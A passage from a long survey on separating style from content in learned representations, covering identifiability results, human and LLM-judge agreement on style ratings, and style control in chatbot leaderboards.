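In practice, the style and content directions are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular, and the 2026 paper includes a theorem for this case. Content is still recovered, but the style code may contain traces of it. The possible leak depends on how far the directions are from perpendicular, how strongly content affects the picture, and how clearly the learned style code affects it. The leak disappears at 90 degrees, but at 80 degrees about 17% of the length of a small content change lies along the style direction (cos 80° ≈ 0.17), and the style code can pick up that part.

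The condition also depends on how one measures the data. Doubling the scale of the first pixel turns the two directions into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are no longer perpendicular, although nothing in the scene has changed. Such rescaling doesn't affect statistical independence.

The team tested its model by translating pictures between dogs, cats and wild animals. The model scored 7.1 on FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, compared with 10.5 for a model based on Shrestha and Fu's independence condition. FID doesn't measure whether the content survived, and the evidence on that point is mainly a selection of examples. In one, the independence-based model should have changed only an animal's pose but produced a lion, a wolf and a leopard. The new model made a similar mistake without the penalty for directions that aren't perpendicular, producing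 a tiger and a leopard.

In this experiment, pose is the content and breed is the style, because the photographs are sorted by type of animal and the collections have pose in common. Someone writing a caption would probably treat the leopard as the content.

### Notes within a recording

Wu and colleagues' variance-invariance method relies on differences in how content and style vary within and between samples. It uses neither altered copies nor labelled domains.

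Suppose a violin plays C, E, G and a flute plays E, G, C. Pitch, the content, varies within each recording but has the same average in both. Timbre, the style, is constant within each recording but differs between them. The method measures variation as the average distance between codes, and computes it for the content code and the style code, both within samples and between sample averages. Training adds a penalty unless four conditions hold: content varies much more within samples than between them, style varies much more between samples than within them, content varies more than style within samples, and style varies more than content between samples. An autoencoder reconstructs each note from the two codes, so together they have to preserve the sound. The model also replaces each content code with the nearest entry in a small codebook, which pushes content towards a fixed set of symbols.

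The researchers searched notes from 12 instruments for sounds with similar codes and scored how often the results matched in pitch or instrument. With 12 codebook entries, the content code scored 89.9% for pitch and 9.3% for instrument, while the style code scored 8.9% for pitch and 87.5% for instrument. A model trained with labels for both properties did only slightly better, with 90.4% for pitch and 90.5% for instrument. With 24 entries, the scores of the model trained without labels fell to 76.2% for pitch and 68.9% for instrument.

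The separation was weaker on recorded speech, where a simple classifier identified the speech sound 52.1% of the time from the content code and 40.4% from the style code. Someone must also cut the recordings into notes or sounds beforehand, and the method can't handle several notes at once. Wu and colleagues support the method with experiments but do not prove that it recovers the true blocks.

### Pairs of sentences

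The newest result on text comes from Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, published in August. Their method splits a sentence's embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents it, into a content code and a style code. It uses pairs of sentences with the same content and different styles, and other pairs with the same style and different content. Training penalises three errors:

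- content codes that differ when the content is the same;
- style codes that differ when the style is the same;
- failure to reconstruct the original embedding from the two codes.

If all three errors are zero, the content code depends only on content and the style code only on style. Zero error on the first two requirements prevents each code from varying with the other block, and zero reconstruction error prevents the codes from discarding information. Any two solutions differ only by a one-to-one relabelling within each block. The proof assumes that each combination of content and style has its own embedding, and that content and style are independent.

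Wibisono and Wang tested this on simple reviews in which the content is a food or drink and the style is a pair of positive or negative adjectives. Two existing style embeddings still revealed whether a review was about food or drink, with accuracies of 97% and 96%. A classifier using the new style code got this right only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, but identified the sentiment perfectly.

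The method did much worse on 20,000 news headlines. The researchers had a language model write the pairs and told it to keep the "grammatical skeleton" when changing only the content. The style code then captured mostly grammar. When the system rewrote a headline about West Australians boasting of their lettuce in the style of one about Vietnamese flight restrictions, it produced "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians." Wibisono and Wang attribute the failure to pairs that defined style too narrowly.

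### Facts that can support the choice

In each of these methods, the choice of alterations, domains, samples or pairs already divides style from content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge this about alterations. Ma, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *SCFlow*, call the boundary ambiguous and subjective. They train their model on 10,000 pictures that an image generator has redrawn in each of 51 artistic styles, so content is whatever the generator preserves. Fu, Dong and Meng (2025), in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, define style as the part of a picture's code perpendicular to its content. They learn the content direction from copies made by a style-transfer program, so that program largely determines what counts as content.

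Some choices about how to divide style from content rest on facts about causes, which people can be wrong about, so the division isn't only a matter of taste. In the rendered scenes, hares tend to match the colour of their surroundings, as some real hares do. The kind of object influences its colour, since replacing a hare with a teapot would change the colour one should expect. Recolouring a hare doesn't change what kind of object it is. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow for influence in this direction, from content to style.

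Other choices depend on the task. Wibisono and Wang imagine an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. She can make the wording more direct, but she can't change the subject from Bayesian statistics to organic chemistry. They therefore define content as what the user may not change and style as what the user may change, and accept that sentiment can be either. Once the task is clear, evidence can often show whether a feature is style or content. If the colour of a mark on the skin helps doctors to diagnose it, a model trained on randomly recoloured photographs will lose useful information, even if its designer considers colour to be style.

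Such causal facts narrow the choice but don't always settle it. A researcher can dim the lamp or repaint the teapot without changing what kind of object the teapot is, and the causal facts don't determine which of the two to vary. The researcher can decide based on the model's purpose, but that purpose is also something people choose.

### Separated but unreadable

Even a perfect separation may leave the content code hard to read, because every theorem here recovers content only up to an invertible map. This does little harm if the content is a single continuous number, because a continuous invertible map of one number either always increases or always decreases, as concept alignment requires.

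With two numbers, the map can be much worse. Suppose the content of a picture is the width and height of an object, measured from their averages. Plot the two as a point and turn it around the centre by 90 degrees for each unit of distance. Anyone who knows the rule can undo it, because turning a point doesn't change its distance from the centre. For an object of average height, the codes are:

| Width | First latent | Second latent |
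|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

As the object gets steadily wider, the first latent falls and then rises past zero, while the second changes differently. The code meets the definition of block-identifiability because it contains all the content and no style. It fails concept alignment because neither latent can be labeled "width" or "height". If width and height are independent standard normal variables, the twisted code has the same distribution as the original, so the training objective does not penalize it.

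Trained models may distort content less than the theorem allows. In the hardest setting with artificial data, von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted the content from the code almost perfectly with a linear regression (R² = 0.98). But a code made of sums and differences of the content variables would also pass that test.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes between learning the same representation every time, up to a simple transformation, and learning one that corresponds to a particular component of the process that generated the data. Recovering a block achieves the second for content as a whole, but not for its individual factors. The paper also reports that an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA disentangled several benchmark datasets about as well as some of the best existing models. A similar step could separate the factors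 in a content block that mixes them linearly, though it couldn't undo the twist in the table. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) aims to identify individual content factors through the design of the alterations.

Content is easier to interpret when it consists of a few distinct symbols, because an invertible map can then only swap their labels, and a person can learn what each label means from a short table. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with musical notes, matching each of the 12 codebook entries to one pitch gave an accuracy of 99.8%. On photographs of house numbers, where the model had 20 entries for ten digits, the accuracy was 47.6%, so labeling each entry with a digit would be wrong more often than right.

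## How well people and model judges tell style from content

Checking whether a representation separates pitch from timbre is easy when every recorded note is labeled with its pitch and instrument. Rewritten sentences rarely have such labels for style and content, so researchers who work on text style transfer (rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content) often ask people to rate the two separately. These ratings are useful only if people can judge style without being influenced by content, and content without being influenced by style.

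### Early ratings of rewritten text

In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) studied Yelp reviews that three systems had rewritten to reverse their sentiment, though whether sentiment counts as style is disputed. For each system, three raters on Mechanical Turk compared 244 rewritten texts with the originals and scored how similar the content was on a scale from 1 to 5. Earlier researchers had asked raters to ignore stylistic words. Mir and colleagues suspected that raters would disagree about which words were stylistic, so they tried hiding those words.

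To find the words to mask, they trained a simple classifier to predict a review's sentiment and listed the words that most influenced its predictions, such as "horrible" and "mouthwatering". They then replaced each listed word with a placeholder. For example, when a system had changed "incompetent" staff to "amazing" staff, raters saw the same placeholder in both versions. Masking raised the raters' average Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, from 0.173 to 0.297, with increases for all three systems.

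The result fits the suspicion, but masking also changed what the raters were judging. Whether the staff are incompetent or amazing is part of what the review claims, and a rater who sees only a placeholder can't count that change as a loss of content. The raters also no longer had to agree on which words were stylistic, because the classifier had already selected them. A fixed list of such words doesn't account for context. Mir and colleagues point out that "dog" has a different role in "That is a man with a dog" than in "That man is a dog".

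Experts can have trouble ignoring content too. Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, defined style by counts of features such as pronouns, prepositions and punctuation. They took sentences from gothic novels, philosophy books and pulp science fiction, kept the content words, and had models rewrite each sentence in the style of another genre. Three doctoral students of English literature, who had all passed exams that included identifying the genre and era of texts, then guessed the genres.

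On original sentences, the students were right 80%, 88% and 80% of the time. On rewritten ones, they chose the intended genre only 17% to 24% of the time, below the 33% expected from random guessing. A reader who always recognised the original genre would score 0%, so results below chance suggest that the students were still relying on the original content. They said they reacted immediately to key words, such as "space" for science fiction. Gero and colleagues call this the "vampires in space" problem, because a gothic sentence rewritten as science fiction still has a vampire in it.

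Content is probably not the whole explanation. In a second task, the students knew the original genre and only had to choose between the other two. They were right 48% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so they could hardly detect the new style even with the old genre ruled out. Many of the rewrites were also ungrammatical. The best evidence that the rewrites had changed style came from a classifier run on text with the nouns, verbs and adjectives hidden, which assigned 84% of them to the intended genre. But the same classifier had already picked the best of 16 candidates for each sentence. When the rewriting model picked the best candidate itself, the figure was 38%.

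How much raters agree about style can also depend on which style they are judging. Lai, Toral and Nissim (2023), in *Multidimensional Evaluation for Text Style Transfer Using ChatGPT*, analysed human ratings of sentences that systems had made more or less formal. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when raters put the sentences in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Agreement on content was about 0.5 in both directions. Agreement on style was 0.44 when the aim was formal writing but only 0.02 when the aim was informal writing. The raters seemed to share a standard for formality but not for informality.

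Lai and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate the same sentences. Its ratings of informal style had a correlation of 0.17 with the human ratings, which is weak but higher than the correlation among the human raters. ChatGPT's ratings were not always consistent. When two systems produced the same sentence, it gave one 90 out of 100 for preserving content and the other 100.

### Recent ratings of an author's style

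Newer studies often test whether a text matches a particular author's style separately from its meaning or quality. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), raters see a sample of the target author's writing and choose which of two rewrites is closer to it, or answer "tie" or "neither". They can also tick reasons, such as vocabulary or tone. For a separate question about meaning, they see the source text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers saw the original author's passage when judging style but not when judging quality. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), judges compared the quality of two passages with the same content, so a preference for one subject over another could not decide the result.

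Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *HyperStyler*, also tested whether prospective raters could recognise an author's style. People answered three questions. For every question, they saw five texts by each of two authors and had to say which author had written another text. Only those who answered all three correctly could take part. Someone guessing would pass one time in eight, so the test should have excluded most, but not all, of the people who couldn't tell the authors apart.

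In the main task, the raters read eight texts by a target author. They then saw a text by someone else and a system's rewrite of it, and chose the one the target author was more likely to have written. They were told to consider sentence structure, word choice and tone, not topic. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10. Topic is unlikely to explain the low agreement, since a rewrite has roughly the same topic as its source. The texts were typically one to three sentences long, which may be too short for most people to recognise an author's habits.

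Averages can be useful even when raters often disagree on individual texts. Shin and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters on each of 100 items per system. Raters chose the rewrite over the source 61% of the time for the best system and 44% for the worst, a statistically significant difference.

*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports almost the same alpha, 0.103, for 180 items. Raters compared two rewrites of a post and chose the one that sounded more like its author. The paper relies mainly on Gwet's AC1, which was 0.303 for the same answers and differs from alpha in how much agreement it attributes to chance.

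Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of preferring system A's rewrite, whatever the item. Two raters will then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Alpha is about 0, because the shared preference for A is enough to produce all of this agreement by chance. AC1 is (0.68 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.53, because its formula puts chance agreement at only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. The answers are good evidence that people prefer A overall, but almost no evidence about which particular rewrites are better. In the actual study, agreement was slightly higher when the two rewrites differed more in style, according to a computed measure (rank correlation 0.17).

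People seem to agree more about content than about style. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators compared texts and repeated the comparison a month later. Their agreement was 0.736 on content, lower on style, and lowest on copy-editing, at about 0.385.

Even recognising when someone is talking about style can be difficult. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how beliefs about authorship affect judgements of literary style, two coders classified the reasons given for those judgements. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 on whether a reason mentioned formal constraints, but 0.49 on whether it mentioned fit with a genre or style. When both identified a remark as being about style, they nearly always agreed on whether it was favourable.

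The nearest comparison for pictures is the experiment with dimensions from vision models, in which people agreed only moderately about which dimensions reflected appearance. Appearance includes properties such as colour and texture, so the experiment did not measure agreement about artistic style.

### How much content gives style away

Automatic style classifiers can depend on content as much as Gero's students did, just as a program can identify authors by their favourite topics, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, introduced a measure of this problem in June:

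α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

Here C is the content, S is the style label, H(S) is the uncertainty about the style, and I(C; S) is the mutual information between content and style. The fraction is the share of the uncertainty about style that knowing the content removes, and α is the share that remains.

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of passages from two translations of the Bible. The translation is the style and the passage is the content. H(S) is 1 bit because the two translations are equally common. If the first translation supplies only Genesis and the second only Exodus, knowing the passage is enough to identify the translation, so I(C; S) is also 1 bit and α = 1 − 1/1 = 0. If both translations supply the same passages, knowing the passage doesn't help identify the translation, so I(C; S) is 0 and α = 1.

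For a case between the extremes, suppose each translation supplies ten passages, four of them shared with the other. Eight of the 20 texts then come from shared passages, where content leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which translation a text came from. For the other 12, content leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 8/20 = 0.4 bits, so content provides 0.6 bits of information about the translation, and α is 0.4.

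Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two English translations at different levels of overlap, then tested each classifier at every level. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap in training | Accuracy at overlap 0 | Accuracy at overlap 0.4 | Accuracy at overlap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 88.6% | 86.7% |

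The classifier trained without overlap has the highest score in the table, but it is only slightly better than guessing when both translations contain the same passages. The classifier trained with full overlap does about equally well in every test, which shows that the translations differ in ways a classifier can learn. Its internal representation also contained less information about content. When Liu and colleagues used these representations to match passages across translations, they succeeded more than 70% of the time with classifiers trained at zero overlap and less than 10% of the time with those trained at full overlap.

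Researchers in text style transfer often use a classifier to check whether a rewrite has the intended style. If the classifier depends on content, it may give higher scores to systems that change the content. Gero's three genres probably have little overlap, and a classifier that saw only nouns, verbs and adjectives identified the genre 80% of the time.

The measure treats the content of two passages as either the same or different, so two similar psalms count as unrelated. It also assumes that translations of a passage have the same content, even where the translators understood it differently. The experiments used only Bible translations and one type of classifier, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

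### Style control in chatbot rankings

Content and style also become mixed when people rate chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between the two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organisation added style to this model:

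log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each γ is the estimated effect of one difference on the vote. Fitting the strengths and effects together gives an estimate of how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS divided each difference by the total for both answers. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) is therefore 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalised the differences so that their effects would be comparable.

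Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, then an answer one unit longer than a rival from an equally strong model would get about 56% of the votes. The change in ranking was large for some models:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
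|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |

The Gemini model rises in the ranking when the analysis controls for length and falls when it controls for formatting, so the corrected ranking depends on which features count as style. The coefficients also depend on which other features the analysis includes. Leaving out length raises the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer, so the list term absorbs some of the effect of length.

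The estimated effect of length could include some of the effect of quality in the same way. Suppose someone asks how to mend a puncture, and one model gives all six steps while another leaves out two. The voter prefers the first answer because it works, but it is also longer. If this happens often, the analysis attributes some of the benefit of completeness to length, and models that give complete answers lose credit for it. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may be correlated, as in step-by-step explanations, and says it hopes to run randomised trials. Such a trial could lengthen some answers with sentences that add no information.

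Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the analysis to emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh tone. Treating that tone as style would penalise a model for following instructions.

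Such controls are now common. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

### Experts, crowds and written instructions

The influence of style seems to depend on who gives the ratings and how. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models to predict which of two answers people prefer, using 15 million pairs from question-and-answer forums. They compared the predictions with labels from expert annotators, Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4. Adding LMSYS's four style terms hardly affected how well the predictions matched the experts' labels, but it considerably affected how well they matched the labels from voters and GPT-4.

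This suggests that the experts paid less attention to length and formatting. But they also followed specific guidelines, and the researchers who collected their labels checked whether several annotators agreed. The comparison can't show whether expertise, instructions or checking made the difference, and the three groups also judged different answers.

The prediction models at first relied on length more than people do. Early in training, one model correctly predicted the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. More training gradually raised the second figure without lowering the first.

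Wang and colleagues also compared two tests that use a language model as the judge. The Arena-Hard judge is instructed to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, while the AlpacaEval judge is instructed only to choose the best output from a human perspective. Without a correction for length, AlpacaEval scores closely tracked answer length. Arena-Hard results changed much less when the researchers controlled for style. The instruction to look for conciseness may explain this, although the Arena-Hard judge also reasons step by step before deciding.

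Both human and model judges may accept poor content if it is well presented. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of model judges also do not track more concrete measures of a model's behaviour.

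### The same research idea in different styles

Ji, Li and colleagues (August 2026) ran the most direct recent test of model judges in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making the idea sound more confident, more novel or part of a grand vision. Others changed the substance by removing support, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. Six models scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

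For the four general-purpose judges, Ji and colleagues report an average difference of 0.566 points between the scores of a restyled version and a plain paraphrase. The judges gave the version with better substance a higher score 50.4% of the time, and they scored a strong idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language 55.4% of the time. Ties count as failures in both percentages, so either can fall below 50% without the judge preferring the worse idea.

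A judge can be unreliable even if its scores barely change with style. When OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, also received a fixed list of related papers, restyling changed its scores by only 0.078 points. But it never gave the better idea a higher score in either of the other two tests, so the small change reflected a general insensitivity to what it was judging.

Some of the changes in score may be justified. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.185 points, but clarity depends partly on presentation, so a judge may be right to give a confusing version a lower score. The 0.702-point change in feasibility is harder to justify, because a more ambitious tone doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out.

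These conclusions hold only if restyling left the substance unchanged, so Ji and colleagues had two annotators compare a sample of restyled versions with their originals. The annotators found the same substance in 93.1% of 320 pairs according to the paper's text, but in 92.5% of 240 pairs according to its table. In the table, the rate fell as the style became more extreme, from 97.5% for plain paraphrases to 87.5% for versions that combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical value. The annotators judged the quality to be the same in only 82.5% of the combined versions. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a response to real changes in content, though these changes seem too rare to explain most of it.

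Telling the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring had little effect on average. The score difference between styles rose slightly, to 0.581 points, and the other two results improved to 55.1% and 57.1%. The effect varied widely between models. When the judges had no related papers to consult, the instruction raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-27B recognised better substance from 51% to 76%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 76% to 48%.

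Ji and colleagues got better results with more specific instructions. They trained a small model to identify each text's style and list what the judge should discount, such as unnecessary detail. With this help, judges recognised better substance 75.9% of the time and preferred the strong but plain idea 89.9% of the time. The difference between styles fell only to 0.501 points, so the help mainly made judges better at recognising substance. When a large general-purpose model wrote the advice instead, the difference rose to 0.999 points, apparently because the judges overcorrected.

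## Whether human evaluation can be the final standard

To check that restyling had left the substance of research ideas unchanged, Ji and colleagues asked human annotators. Researchers often fall back on people in this way, even when their own results show how easily style misleads a judge. For disentangled representations, there is an argument that people should have the last word:

1. Disentangling is valuable because people can use the separated factors.
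2. Data alone do not determine which factors to separate.
3. Only people can say which factors are meaningful.
4. People's verdict on whether a model has separated the right factors is therefore final.

Several researchers accept parts of this argument. Do and Tran define disentangling as sorting information into representations that each match a concept "defined by humans", and they require a good score to agree with what people see in the pictures. Klotz and colleagues start from the common view that human evaluation is the gold standard for interpretability. The best practical support for the argument is that people sometimes notice failures that scores miss.

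### What people see in traversals

Researchers originally evaluated disentanglement by looking at latent traversals. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) gives an example in which a row was supposed to show the digit 5 at different angles, but some of the pictures showed a 0 or a 6, so the model had not fully separated rotation from digit identity.

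*β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) compared such inspection with the score that Higgins and colleagues introduced with β-VAE, which measures how accurately a classifier can guess from the latents which factor was held fixed. Higgins and colleagues had reported 99.2% on dSprites, after leaving out shape and discarding the worst half of their training runs. With the same type of network and no runs discarded, Fil and colleagues got a median of 95.2% without shape and 76.6% with it. A network better suited to images often came close to 100% without shape and reached about 90% with it. But when they looked at example traversals, they judged that the models had generally learned only two out of five latents well, and that even those might be entangled.

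Kim and Mnih had already explained how a code can get a perfect score with a factor missing. Suppose a code has one latent for position and one for size, but none for rotation. When the test fixes position or size, the matching latent stays still. When it fixes rotation, both latents change. The classifier can learn to answer "rotation" whenever both change, and so be right every time. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that scored 100% in this way. It used three latents, for the two coordinates and size, and ignored rotation, as anyone can see from its traversals.

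These cases are good evidence against that score, but other scores would also have revealed the problem. A regressor could not predict rotation from the code Kim and Mnih describe, and rotation would score zero on MIG. The visual judgment in the reproduction study is also limited, because Fil and colleagues did not recruit a panel of raters and trained each dSprites model from only four random starts.

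Inspection is better for detecting failure than for confirming success. If changing one latent makes a heart grow as it moves, that latent mixes size with position. A heart that only moves shows that nothing else changed for that starting picture and that range of values. Kim and Mnih object to human rating but accept that traversals are useful for spotting a model that has failed. On the choice of range, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* found that using one fixed range for every example can miss the values a latent usually takes, and that centring the range on each example's own code worked better.

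Some data can't be inspected by eye. One dataset in the same paper records the activity of 20,264 genes in tumour samples, and these measurements have no natural visual form. On ordinary image datasets, visual inspection can agree with metric scores. In *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021), the models with the best scores also had the most informative traversals.

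### Problems with the argument

The first premise is only partly true, because people also want disentangled codes for purposes that don't require anyone to read them. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Matthey, Duan and colleagues, 2019) ranked trained VAEs with a disentanglement score that needs no labels, then tested whether the ranking predicted usefulness. None of the measurements required a person to judge whether a latent looked sensible. The score's average rank correlation was 0.8 with fairness, meaning how little a classifier's predictions depend on a sensitive attribute, and 0.56 with how efficiently an artificial agent learned a task. The agent needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate with the best-ranked models than with the worst-ranked.

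The second premise is true of unlabelled data and unrestricted models, but pairs and interventions can supply the missing information without a rater. The training method can also favour one set of factors. Matthey, Duan and colleagues rely on a finding by Rolinek and colleagues that VAE training pushes the latents to change a picture in perpendicular directions, separated by how strongly they affect the pixels. Moving a sprite typically changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size tend to end up in different latents. VAEs trained on the same data should therefore learn the same code, apart from the order and sign of the latents. A code can thus be selected without human judgment, although this doesn't make it meaningful.

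One objection to the third premise is that some real factors lie outside what people can perceive or name. Whitney's share-price latent, for example, would track a real factor that has no name. Physics can also determine what a latent should mean. In *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder* (2025), some latents represent quantities in known physical equations and others capture whatever the equations leave out. People wrote those equations, but they aren't wrong just because human raters can't see a quantity in the measurements.

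Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people can choose which factors a code should separate without being reliable judges of whether it separates them. Similarly, a customer who orders a two-metre table decides its length, but a tape measure is better than the customer's eye for checking it.

Interpretability is a special case because it depends on what a given person can understand. If that person can't predict what a latent does, no computed score can show that the latent is interpretable to them. But their predictions are better evidence than their impressions. *GANravel* (2023), a tool that lets users separate the controls of an image generator, asked participants to rate their success at disentangling on a seven-point scale. Such ratings measure how satisfied users were, not necessarily how well they could predict what a control would do to a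 new picture.

### What a final standard would need

A final standard should give the same answer whoever applies it and however the researcher displays the model. It should detect factors that people have not met before, and it should stay reliable when developers train models to do well on it. Human evaluation can mean asking for opinions, measuring how well people do a task, or comparing a representation with expert labels. None of these methods meets every requirement.

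| Requirement | Opinions | Task performance | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Varies widely with the question | Less important, because each answer is right or wrong | Good when experts share a definition |
| Stability under changes of display | Poor | Limited | Good, because experts label the data and not the model |
| Coverage of unfamiliar factors | Poor | Possible if people can learn by trying | Limited to what the experts can name |
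| Resistance to models trained to please | Poor | Partial | Partial, because a model can match the labels and still leak |

People agree fairly well when the question is narrow. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), annotators judged whether groups of words from a language model formed a meaningful concept, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether interpretations of 40 sparse autoencoder features were plausible, with a kappa of 0.83. Both specialised in this kind of research, so other readers might agree less. Four annotators in *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reached 0.75 on whether a text showed ambition or envy, using a written definition of each. All three figures are far above the 0.10 that raters reached when matching short texts to an author's style.

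People agree more easily on which features deserve a name than on what each name covers. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), five annotators grouped and named the activations behind an image classifier's decisions. They largely agreed on which activations to name, but one annotator used "eye" for activations that another had divided into "head", "eye" and "head and wing". Sometimes the disagreement is only about wording. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021) compared its own directions in an image generator with simpler alternatives. Annotators' descriptions of the new directions shared fewer words than their descriptions of the alternatives, but were closer in meaning.

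Agreement matters less when a task has a correct answer. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features and predicted whether each feature would be active on a passage. Their combined predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages, where guessing would get about 15. Each prediction could be checked against the feature's actual activity, so the result did not depend on the experts' sense of understanding. The features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so a typical feature would probably be harder to predict.

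Researchers can also use human predictions to test a model judge. In *C²R*, three annotators repeated the work of the judge that scores feature descriptions. They matched it on 97.3% of predictions, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. If a feature is inactive on most passages, two judges can agree on nearly all of them and still differ on the few that separate a good description from a bad one.

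Display can affect how people perform tasks as well as the opinions they give. In the slider study's guessing task, people misread horizontal position because of how the pictures were laid out. Careful design can remove some of these influences. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), nine annotators named concepts from lists of associated words, without seeing the names a language model had given those concepts. In a later phase, eight annotators rated the model's name alongside two human ones and names taken from neighbouring concepts. The order was random, nobody knew where a name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. This prevented raters from favouring a name because a person wrote it, but they saw each concept only as a list of words, and example sentences might have led to different ratings.

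Opinions about an unfamiliar latent can mislead, because a rater may call it meaningless simply because they have no word for it. Working on a task gives people a chance to learn what the latent does, as the grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero. Labels can't give them that chance, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations limit how well their method can match features to concepts.

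There seems to be no direct experiment on models trained to score well with people who rate latents, but such a model could succeed by leaving factors out. If a developer keeps whichever model has the tidiest traversals, a model that varies only position and size, and ignores shape and rotation, would produce cleaner rows than one that attempts all five factors. Raters who see only the rows may not notice what is missing. Slider tasks have a similar weakness, since targets are easier to match when the model produces a narrow range of pictures. Using real pictures as targets, instead of pictures the model made, would expose some of these omissions. Expert labels exist before the model does, so it can't influence them, but its latents can match every label and still contain hidden extra information.

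### Rival standards

Known factors are the most exact standard. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the result doesn't depend on a rater's mood. Kim and Mnih suggest that a reliable score based on known factors could serve as a gold standard for testing scores that need no labels. Researchers evaluate with known factors even when a method trains without them. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), for instance, reports how well its latents correlate with the true variables.

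Known factors can also replace some human work. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) describes assigning latents to factors by hand as slow and liable to make results worse. Its automatic procedure raised one model's scores on two tasks from 0.69 to 0.70 and from 0.67 to 0.71. But the procedure needs labels, and people still have to decide what to label. Matthey, Duan and colleagues object that such scores treat only one list of factors as correct, although colour and position can each be described in several equally valid ways.

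Intervention tests are better at separating a real response from a coincidence. Klotz and colleagues checked whether several scores could distinguish trained sparse autoencoders from an untrained one, which should be easy. Their own score, which measures how features respond when one attribute of a picture changes, fell to nearly zero for the untrained autoencoder. A second score, which measures the similarity of the pictures that activate a feature, hardly changed. A third, which measures how well the autoencoder preserves the similarities between pictures, was higher for the untrained autoencoder.

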